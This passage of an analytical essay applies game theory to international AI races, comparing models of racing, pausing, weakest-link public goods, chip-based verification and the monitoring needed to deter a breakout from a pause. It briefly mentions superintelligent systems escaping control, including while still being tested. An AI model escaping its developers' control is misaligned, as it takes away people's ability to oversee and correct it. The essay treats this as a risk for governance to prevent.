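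That result is probably too optimistic, because in the model a country loses its head start as soon as its rival also accelerates, whereas a real developer would keep the progress it had made. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms' capabilities accumulate and find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, even though the firms can keep responding to each other.

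### Leaders, laggards and four worlds

The two countries in RAND's model are identical. Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead, and their model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when a country loses nothing by coming second, to 1, when the winner takes all. *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and σ is technological uncertainty.

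A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* for losing to a rival that wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, so there is no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction was often around 5 percent but many respondents gave higher odds of a broader catastrophe.

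Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. From the paper's formulas, one can work out where the game changes:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, racing is the only equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are equilibria. This is Trust, which is an assurance game.
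- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state does better to pause even if its rival races. This is Safe Harmony.

So a pause becomes possible once the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. If the risk were 5 percent instead of 15, the ratio would have to be about 2.9.

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the capability gap is 0.2 and *C* is 2, the payoffs are roughly:

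| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better to pause whatever the laggard does, because it is likely to win anyway and racing mostly adds danger. The laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, but racing against a paused leader raises that to 38 percent. Its victory would carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but it expects to lose almost everything if it pauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some evidence that people behave this way, since participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

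With a smaller gap of 0.1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race even if the leader paused, so both race. This outcome falls under Preemption, but the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because only the laggard prefers to race whatever the other side does.

The laggard in this example refuses to pause because one side still ends up with superintelligence after a pause. That side is usually the leader, so pausing usually means accepting a safe defeat. If the loser of a safe contest kept 40 percent of the winner's payoff, the laggard would pause too.

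Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and find that more uncertainty favors a pause. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the first threshold between equal states from 1.6 to about 0.8. In the formulas, however, one side always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the contest. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's odds and is therefore less tempting. A state that doubted whether superintelligence was possible might instead see little need for a treaty.

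### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman derive the ranking from the assumptions behind the race instead of estimating the payoffs. They begin with the risk of war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept a huge project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win, in which case its own victory would be far from assured.

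A system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. Its abilities would have to grow extremely fast to give one state such an advantage before others caught up, and methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid growth. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or assurance game.

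They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table mistakenly swaps the last two.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

In another example from the same paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival then builds. It would wait only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back. Both examples fit the logic of a trust dilemma, but the earlier one requires only modest evidence.

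Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two powers would keep an agreement they had already made. They propose adding tamper-resistant processors to AI chips, which could prove what the chips had done or block forbidden uses. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each side, winning a race be worth *V*, and both losing and catastrophe be worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement would win an otherwise safe race, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

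*V*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

With *V* at 1.5 and *d* at 0.1, the agreement is stable if *w* is below 0.74. Fast detection would keep *w* near 0.5, because the other side could start racing almost at once. But if *V* is 2, *w* has to be below 0.56, which leaves little room for a head start. If *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*V*, breaking the agreement never pays, however good the odds of winning. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*V*, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

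The choice of hardware affects *w*. If the chips only report violations, both sides can quickly put them to forbidden uses once the agreement collapses. Chips that block violations make cheating harder, but a state that bypasses the block could pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted.

A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse to join at these values, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would accept if the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent, which gives 0.96. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade the leader. In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, the laggard is the one that refuses. The results differ because Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves a rough balance of power, which requires the leader to give up its expected victory, whereas Roussel and colleagues' pause leaves the leader's advantage in place.

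### Which assumptions decide the game

The models differ most in what happens when both sides hold back:

| Model | Result of mutual restraint | Condition for it to be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country develops AGI cautiously | *c* is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) |
| Roussel and colleagues | One state wins safely, usually the leader | *C* is above a threshold that rises with *W* and with the capability gap |
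| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | Racing alone endangers a state more than a mutual pause |
| Aarne and Petrie | The balance of power continues | *V*(1 − *d*)*w* is below 1 |

In the first two models, a state may lose to its rival even if both hold back, so states race partly to avoid defeat. That motive disappears if nobody builds the technology during a pause. A state might still break the pause to dominate its rival, so Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends largely on their assumption that states put survival first.

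All four models also assume that haste is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that it is, because racing gives researchers less time to work on safety at each level of capability and competition draws people and computing power away from that work. Haste might also fail to win the race. Abraham and colleagues point out that accelerated development could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the developer down. If caution gave a country the better chance of being first, it would have no reason to accelerate.

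Governments act on the risk they perceive, and two governments may perceive it differently. One government that takes the risk lightly is enough to start the race. Suppose that in the RAND example Country 1 puts *c* at 1 and Country 2 puts it at 2. Country 1 will accelerate whatever Country 2 does. Country 2 would be cautious if Country 1 were, but it expects Country 1 to accelerate, so it accelerates too.

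Doubt about the other side's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose both countries put *c* at 2, but each thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other puts it at 1. Each can then be at most 75 percent sure that the other will hold back, but needs to be 80 percent sure before holding back itself. They race, although both would have preferred not to. A statement of concern would resolve this doubt no better than a promise of restraint. Shared research on the dangers could help more, since it might change what governments believe as well as what they say.

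The value of winning is just as uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews reasons to doubt it. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to reduce any lead. In the RAND model, these effects would narrow the gap between *A* and *B*. If the second mover got 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and a *c* of 1 would be enough for an assurance game. If coming second were better than coming first, neither country would want to hurry.

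But if winning is worth less, the dangers may also be smaller. Katzke and Futerman trace the risk of war and part of the risk of losing control to the same decisive advantage that makes winning attractive. If AI gives no such advantage, a rival has less reason to attack, and development may be slow enough for safety work to keep up. If *c* and the value of winning both fell by half, the game would not change. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent but acknowledge that a link could change the result.

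Rendall and colleagues also question whether both powers are racing, since they think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right and the game is an assurance game, an American sprint to win the race could prompt China to start racing.

### The case that it is still a prisoner's dilemma

The best argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma is that a state racing alone might not be in much danger. If its rival paused, it could build a long lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Aarne and Petrie's model leaves this possibility out, but they concede that a state almost certain to win could give up some of its advantage to lower the risk.

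This would undo the assurance game in the RAND example. If *c* stays at 2 when both countries accelerate, but a lone racer can use its lead to reduce it to 1, then racing alone is again worth 6.6, more than the 6 from mutual caution. A mutual race is worth only 4. The result is a prisoner's dilemma with even more to lose than before. The argument is strong because it gives a reason to betray a cautious rival even when a mutual race is very dangerous.

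It requires the lone racer to recognize danger in time and slow down voluntarily, even when close to winning. The rival must also refrain from attacking, and either stay paused or fall too far behind to matter. A racer would have to be confident of all this before it started, but governments have often been confident on weaker grounds. They may also plan only as far as the next election, which Roussel and colleagues do not model.

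The behavior of the major powers also counts against an optimistic reading, but less than it first appears to. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on Roussel and colleagues' paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest these powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the costs, although it says the perceived danger is rising. But states also race in an assurance game when they do not trust each other, so racing alone does not show which game they are playing. A better test would be how a government responded to convincing evidence that its rival had stopped.

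Which game states are playing may matter less for enforcement than how far each state is from choosing caution. If the original RAND model includes an expected penalty, *t*, for accelerating, caution is better when *pc* + *t* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 1.6 in the example. A country that puts *c* at 2 and faces no penalty needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will be cautious, and so does a country that puts *c* at 1 and faces a penalty of 0.8. A penalty above 1.6 would make either country cautious even if it expected its rival to race.

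## Whether one defector is enough: weakest-link and aggregate-effort restraint

In the RAND model, the first country to accelerate imposes the whole cost *c* on everyone, and a second adds no further harm. Changing this assumption can change which game states are playing, and it also affects who has to join an AI limit. If one reckless project is as dangerous as ten, a limit that leaves out one capable state may protect nobody, but if each project adds its own share of risk, an incomplete limit still makes everyone safer.

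### From a flooded island to five kinds of public good

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of contributions. Hirshleifer contrasted that rule with the weakest link, as on Anarchia, and with the best shot, where supply depends on the single best effort.

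Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, repeats a textbook game in which building a dyke costs each islander 1, and each gets a benefit of 2 if both build:

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A does not build | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, because a free rider's land floods along with everyone else's. In theory, then, free riding should be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in laboratory games.

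Brooks objects that a nervous islander could build a dyke all the way around their own land, which would cost more but work whatever the neighbors do. States could similarly protect themselves against some misuse of AI, for instance by stockpiling vaccines in case someone uses it to design a pathogen. No state could protect itself this way against a system that nobody can stop, so the weakest-link idea fits loss of control better than misuse.

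Barrett later expanded the classification to five types in the book *Why Cooperate?*. An essay by the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the scheme, which includes these features:

| Type | Supply depends on | Example | What countries must agree on | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a group | Asteroid defense | What to do and who pays | Not normally |
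| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication | Minimum standards for everyone | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort | Slowing climate change | What each country will do | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Bans on nuclear testing | What not to do | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | A common standard | No, but enough countries must join |

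The category of mutual restraint, which an AI limit seems to fit, describes what countries do or refrain from doing, but not how their choices combine. Restraint in testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere resembles an aggregate-effort problem, because each test adds to the fallout. Restraint in using the weapons resembles a weakest-link problem, because a single use could end the taboo against using them.

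The exception in the weakest-link row matters for AI. A weakest-link good gives states an assurance game only if each of them values the good enough to do its part. Barrett's example, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), is disease eradication. If eliminating the disease at home is worthwhile for a country once every other country has done so, eradication is a coordination game. If it is not worthwhile even for the last country, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, an islander on Anarchia who valued protection at only 0.5 would refuse to spend 1 on a dyke even if everyone else had built one.

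### How writers have classified AI safety

In an essay, AI Impacts imagines a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. Each government might try to keep the benefits for its own country, and fear of this could start a race in which states neglect safety. AI Impacts classifies protection against such behavior as mutual restraint, and suggests that a taboo like the one on nuclear weapons might help. It classifies the technical problem of making AI safe as a single-best-effort problem, and expects that governments would make a substantial attempt to solve it if there were no race.

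Asteroid defense is a comparison case. Barrett argues in a commentary for Resources that if a massive asteroid were heading for Earth, a single country would gain enough from deflecting it to justify paying for the whole project, so international cooperation would not be necessary.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assigns parts of AI safety to three of the types. It suggests that developing common standards for safety assessments takes an aggregate effort, since developers may otherwise move to countries with looser rules. It treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. It classes breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification as a best shot. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified.

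Deflecting an asteroid does not help anyone build a weapon, but some AI safety research could also make AI more dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues point out that better methods for understanding the inner workings of AI models could improve oversight and also lead to more powerful and riskier systems. A government may keep such results from its rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint research could expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Blomquist and colleagues list procedures for responding to incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down among the work that is easier to separate from capabilities.

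A safety method also protects people only if developers use it. Finding one is a best-shot task, since one laboratory can make the discovery for everyone. But if a single careless project could cause a catastrophe, adoption is a weakest-link task, and every project has to use the method. A cheap and effective method would make adoption much easier.

### When dangers add up

Loss of control looks like a weakest-link problem because one uncontrolled system could ruin everyone. But states have to decide whether to race before they know which project, if any, will fail. If each racing project independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe with *n* projects is 1 − 0.95^*n*. If the risk is instead a 5 percent chance that the technology has a hidden flaw that would make any project catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent whether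 one project races or many do.

| Projects racing | Chance of catastrophe if risks are independent | Chance of catastrophe if all share one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% |

If the projects' risks are independent, every project that stops makes the world safer. When one of five stops, the total risk falls from 22.6 to 18.5 percent. Restraint then works like an aggregate effort, even though a single failure would destroy everything. If the projects share a flaw, as in Conitzer's flammable house, one project stopping makes no difference unless all the others stop too.

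Conitzer suspects that AI lies between the extremes, which is plausible because rival developers use similar methods and could all miss the same flaw, but also make their own mistakes. If each independent project were very dangerous, restraint would again resemble a weakest link. With a 90 percent risk per project, the first project would cut the chance of survival to 10 percent, and a second would lower it by only 9 more percentage points, to 1 percent.

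Smaller accidents add up more clearly, since each developer may cause its own. Some of the danger from proliferation also adds up, because every additional organization with a dangerous model is another target for thieves. However, if one developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, the others' restraint may achieve little. War is different because a country racing alone might provoke an attack, but two countries racing each other may be much more likely to fight.

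In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends instead on how far the more advanced firm's capabilities have moved beyond a safety threshold, so a firm that is behind adds no danger until it takes the lead. They also assume that each further step beyond the threshold adds no more risk than the one before, and that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk does depend only on the leader, a limit has to restrain the leader and anyone who could overtake it, but it could leave distant followers alone.

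### How the division of harm decides the game

The RAND table can be extended to cover these cases, though Abraham and colleagues do not do so. Let *g* be what a state gains by racing, through a better chance of being first. Suppose the first racer imposes a harm of *c*₁ on each state, and a second racer adds *c*₂.

If its rival pauses, a state that races gains *g* but brings *c*₁ on itself, so it does better by racing if *g* exceeds *c*₁. If its rival races, the state suffers *c*₁ whatever it does, and racing adds *c*₂, so it does better by racing if *g* exceeds *c*₂. The original RAND model is the weakest-link case, in which *c*₂ is zero.

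In the earlier example, *g* was 1.6. Suppose that the total harm from a mutual race is always 2, but that the two racers contribute to it in different proportions:

| *c*₁, *c*₂ | Both pause | State races alone | State pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Assurance |
| 1, 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2, 1.8 | 6 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4 | Chicken |

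In every row, a mutual pause is worth 6 and a mutual race is worth 4, so two governments could agree on how bad a race would be and still be playing any of these games. The prisoner's dilemma arises because each racer causes a harm of 1, which is less than its gain of 1.6, even though together they cause a harm of 2. Chicken, which the original model almost ruled out, arises when most of the danger comes from rivalry. Two racers might hurry each other or go to war, while a lone racer might have time to be careful.

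The enforcement needed depends on how the harm is divided. In the assurance game, as in the RAND example, each state will pause only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, no such confidence is enough, but a penalty above 0.6 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. In chicken, keeping both states paused requires a penalty above 1.4. Without a penalty, a state would pause only if it thought its rival was less than 12.5 percent likely to do so.

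If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the second racer adds 95 percent as much harm as the first. A total harm of 2 then divides into about 1.03 from the first racer and 0.97 from the second, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. With the same total harm, the game would be an assurance game only if each project's risk were above 75 percent.

With independent 5 percent risks, an assurance game exists only if the total harm is between about 3.1 and 3.3. Below that range, each state races whatever the other does, and above it, each state pauses regardless. If the projects share a flaw, any total above 1.6 gives an assurance game. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe is therefore easier to justify if one uncontrolled project would do nearly all the damage, or if rival projects are likely to fail for the same reason. If the risks are small and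 separate, a government might be right that its own project adds little danger, but if many governments reason the same way, the combined danger could become enormous.

### Thresholds and the size of the group

In some cases, restraint has to reach a threshold before it does any good. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models people who decide whether to follow norms for responsible AI research. Each person starts with the same endowment, and following the norm costs a fraction *c* of it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, the group avoids harm. If too few do, there is a probability *r* that every member loses a fraction *m* of the endowment.

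People in the model tend to copy others who are doing better. In simulations with 100 people in groups of up to 20, cooperation did best when it required little sacrifice, when people thought failure was likely and would cause large losses, when groups were small, and when the required share of cooperators was low.

Group size matters because following the norm affects the outcome only when the group would otherwise fall one member short. Suppose following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 0.1 and the expected loss from failure, *rm*, is 0.5. Following the norm is then worthwhile if the chance of being decisive is at least 20 percent. If half the members must follow the norm and each of the others does so with probability one half, that chance is 50 percent in a group of two but only about 18 percent in a group of 20.

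When success requires everyone to cooperate, as in a weakest-link problem, members of a large group must be very confident in one another. Suppose a member of a two-person group should cooperate if the other is at least 20 percent likely to do so. In a group of 20 with the same costs, each of the other 19 would have to be about 92 percent likely to cooperate. Large weakest-link agreements are therefore fragile even when nobody wants to free ride, because small doubts about each member compound into serious doubt that everyone will cooperate.

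LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small, decentralized groups, such as research laboratories or professional organizations. That advice applies poorly to catastrophic risk, because each group in their model succeeds or fails by itself. A careful group of laboratories would not be safe if a careless group elsewhere lost control of its system. States also could not learn by watching reckless groups fail, since a global catastrophe might leave no survivors. A small group would work only if it included everyone able to cause a catastrophe.

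### The argument that AI is harder than arms control

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. Dasdan identifies five conditions that together trap people in a collectively harmful outcome: there are several independent parties, each party's choices harm the others, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, all would prefer joint restraint, and enforcement is very difficult. Dasdan argues that the development of transformative AI meets all five.

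Dasdan's paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds AI harder to limit in eight respects. For example, AI has commercial as well as military value, and civilian and military systems use the same technology. Software is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant, and countries gain prestige from leading in AI, unlike the shame attached to chemical weapons. Dasdan also thinks that governments have less time to reach an agreement and that more parties can afford to enter the race.

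These are good reasons to expect enforcement to be hard, but they do not establish that racing is dominant, meaning the best choice whatever others do. Dasdan argues informally that it is, because a lone racer would gain a decisive advantage and a state that held back while others raced would become obsolete. In the extended RAND model, the first claim assumes that *g* is greater than *c*₁. Yet Dasdan also argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system and end up worse off. If that were also true of a state racing alone, it would do better to pause when its rivals paused, and racing would no longer be dominant.

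The paper's treatment of bank runs has the same problem. Dasdan lists them among cases where defection is dominant, but a depositor has no reason to rush to the bank if nobody else is going to. A bank run is closer to an assurance game, and deposit insurance prevents it by reassuring depositors, without punishing withdrawals. If AI restraint has a similar structure, good verification might do more to sustain it than Dasdan expects.

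Dasdan also calculates a "Tragedy Index" by rating each condition as 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and taking the fifth root of the product. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000. The paper describes this as a difference of orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of four, and it depends on Dasdan's own ratings and on a scale that the paper admits is somewhat arbitrary. (The paper puts today's AI competition at about 1,000, although its formula gives about 1,585.)

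Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence, because both sides went from using dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. That shows how fast countries adopt a useful weapon once they are fighting, but countries at war have little reason to expect restraint from each other. A better test would be to look for something Dasdan says would refute the theory, such as a verifiable voluntary pause of at least 12 months that included the major developers.

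### Who has to take part

A weakest-link AI limit has to restrain only the states that could build a dangerous system, whereas eradicating smallpox required action in every country where the disease remained, however poor. Blomquist and colleagues note that most of the risks may come from a handful of countries, even though the consequences would reach everyone.

The other countries may still have to accept a lighter obligation. Barrett's examples of weakest-link problems include the reflagging of ships, in which owners register their vessels in countries with lax rules. AI companies could likewise move their data centers to a country not bound by the limit. States without frontier developers would therefore need to refuse to host projects that the limit forbids.

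The number of capable states could also grow quickly. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading models' reasoning abilities in early 2025 with a far more efficient training method.

When restraint is an aggregate effort, even an incomplete agreement among capable states is useful. Suppose 20 states could each run one project with an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and 15 of them agree to stop. The total risk falls from 64 to 23 percent. Outsiders might respond by racing harder, much as Barrett warns, in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, that polluting industries can move to countries without emissions limits. If the five remaining states ran two projects each, the risk would be 40 percent, still below 64. But each of the 15 would be tempted to leave, so an aggregate-effort limit can work without some capable states but needs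 penalties to keep the others in.

A weakest-link limit fails if any state races, which gives a reluctant state bargaining power. Suppose *c*₁ is 2 and *c*₂ is 0, but one state would gain 2.5 from racing instead of 1.6. It would race even if every other state paused, and only a penalty or payment of more than 0.5 would make it pause. Barrett argues that when countries differ this much, those that benefit most may have to compensate the rest. The other states could afford this, since each would avoid a harm of 2. But a state that expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate how much it wanted to race.

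## Models with time, secrecy and costly monitoring

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once. A real limit would last for years, during which a state could change its mind, hide its work and respond to what it learned about its rival. Models that include time can show how quickly states would have to detect cheating and how much they would spend on detecting it.

### Pacing development to match safety

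In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. AI that advances beyond a certain threshold risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Safety research steadily raises this threshold, but AI can advance faster. Pacing means advancing AI only as fast as the threshold rises.

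Suppose that a company developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and going beyond the threshold brings an 8 percent annual risk of disaster. If both companies pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent, or 2 percent after subtracting the risk. If each company had to pick one speed and keep it forever, the growth rates after subtracting risk would be:

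| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 5, 5 | −8, 7 |
| A races | 7, −8 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the companies can see each other's progress and respond to it, which turns it into an assurance game. If A starts to race, B races too, so A gets 2 instead of 7. Pacing is now an equilibrium, although racing is still one too.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, depending on the level of risk. With the growth rates in this example, they are:

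| Annual risk beyond the threshold | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Both companies earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival always races |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A company at the front gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing |

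When the risk is below 5 percent, the companies do not regret racing, because they count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for companies that cared about the wider harm.

Faster safety research also helps, because pacing then reduces growth less. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent.

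Timing also matters. If the companies are already beyond the threshold, pausing leaves them in danger until safety research catches up. With an 8 percent risk and a discount rate of 20 percent a year, two equally advanced companies would wait at most about 1.6 years. If catching up would take longer, they would rather keep racing. Companies that would have kept to a limit adopted early might therefore refuse the same limit a few years later.

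### Hidden models and slow news

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their released ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a rival can see a new model. A company that breaks from pacing can develop at full speed during that delay, and it keeps the resulting lead even if the rival races from then on.

The delay the companies can tolerate depends heavily on the annual risk. With the same growth and discount rates, pacing can continue despite a delay of up to about 8 months if the risk is 5.5 percent, 17 months if it is 6 percent, and more than five years if it is 8 percent. Above 10 percent, the delay makes no difference because neither company wants to go beyond the threshold anyway.

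Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators based at the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Their model assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until it is released. This is doubtful for loss of control, because a system might escape while its developers are still testing it.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes instead that stopping is permanent and that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The first company to stop loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until a disaster occurs. If they learn of it fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race, but each company would still prefer the other to stop first.

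Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for companies to stop racing when each fears that the other will never stop, whatever happens. One solution is for both to stop on an agreed date. But if news travels quickly, a company loses little by racing past the date until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. Very fast news allows another solution, in which one company stops first and expects a willing rival to follow almost at once.

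In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. An agreed date works if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, the companies always race. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, they can stop one after the other. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that a larger improvement would support. The companies can stop despite such low trust only because disaster is extremely likely in this example.

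### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. For that, each government would have to control how fast its developers move. It would also have to value AI much like a company values profit, as a stream of benefits that grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

It would also require that neither state can win outright, because in the model the prospect of the other side racing in response discourages cheating.

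Military rivalry could also make restraint easier, because two states that race only to keep up with each other have more to gain from a verified limit than two companies that both profit from racing. The companies profit because each gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's. Between military rivals, the gain and the loss might be equal. If each side in the earlier example lost 20 percent a year from its rival's progress instead of 10, racing together would bring no growth. The lower boundary would fall from 5 percent to zero while the upper one stayed at 10 percent, so even a small risk would be enough for an assurance game.

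### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, directly models two states, one about six months ahead of the other. The states consider a 36-month pause, which either may secretly break. Gan uses the model to test the pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project.

In Gan's example, each state values survival at 1 and sole control over the technology at another 4, which the two would split evenly in an open race or a pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs a state 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The full payoffs are:

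| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states advance and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a state that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own program and get 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting also reduces the payoff of the state that broke out to 1.0.

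Let *q* be the chance of discovering a breakout in time. A state that breaks out expects 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, and it gets 2.5 by complying. Complying is at least as good if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, so it can be the better choice even when a breakout would probably succeed.

The monitoring needed for a 32 percent chance of discovery depends on the response window. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the leader has 12 months to discover a breakout. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times per month, the chance of at least one discovery in 12 months is 1 − e^(−12*m*). This is 32 percent when *m* is about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

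The states also have to be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs each of them 27*m* in the example. A pause is worth 2.5 to each state and an open race 1.0, so neither will pay more than 1.5, which limits *m* to about 0.056. Gan's condition for an agreement is that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must not exceed the most that both states will pay for. The condition holds at the start of the pause, when the monitoring needed is 0.032 and the limit is 0.056.

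### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, neither state develops more capable AI, but both keep installing computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A follower that breaks out later has the same capability gap to close but more chips to close it with, so the leader has less time to respond.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed to deter (*m*) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
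|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The states would rather race and get 1.0 than pay for an agreement worth 0.70. If the leader's critical window is shorter than 6.89 months, deterring a breakout costs more than the states gain from the pause. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, so the states can sustain cooperation until then.

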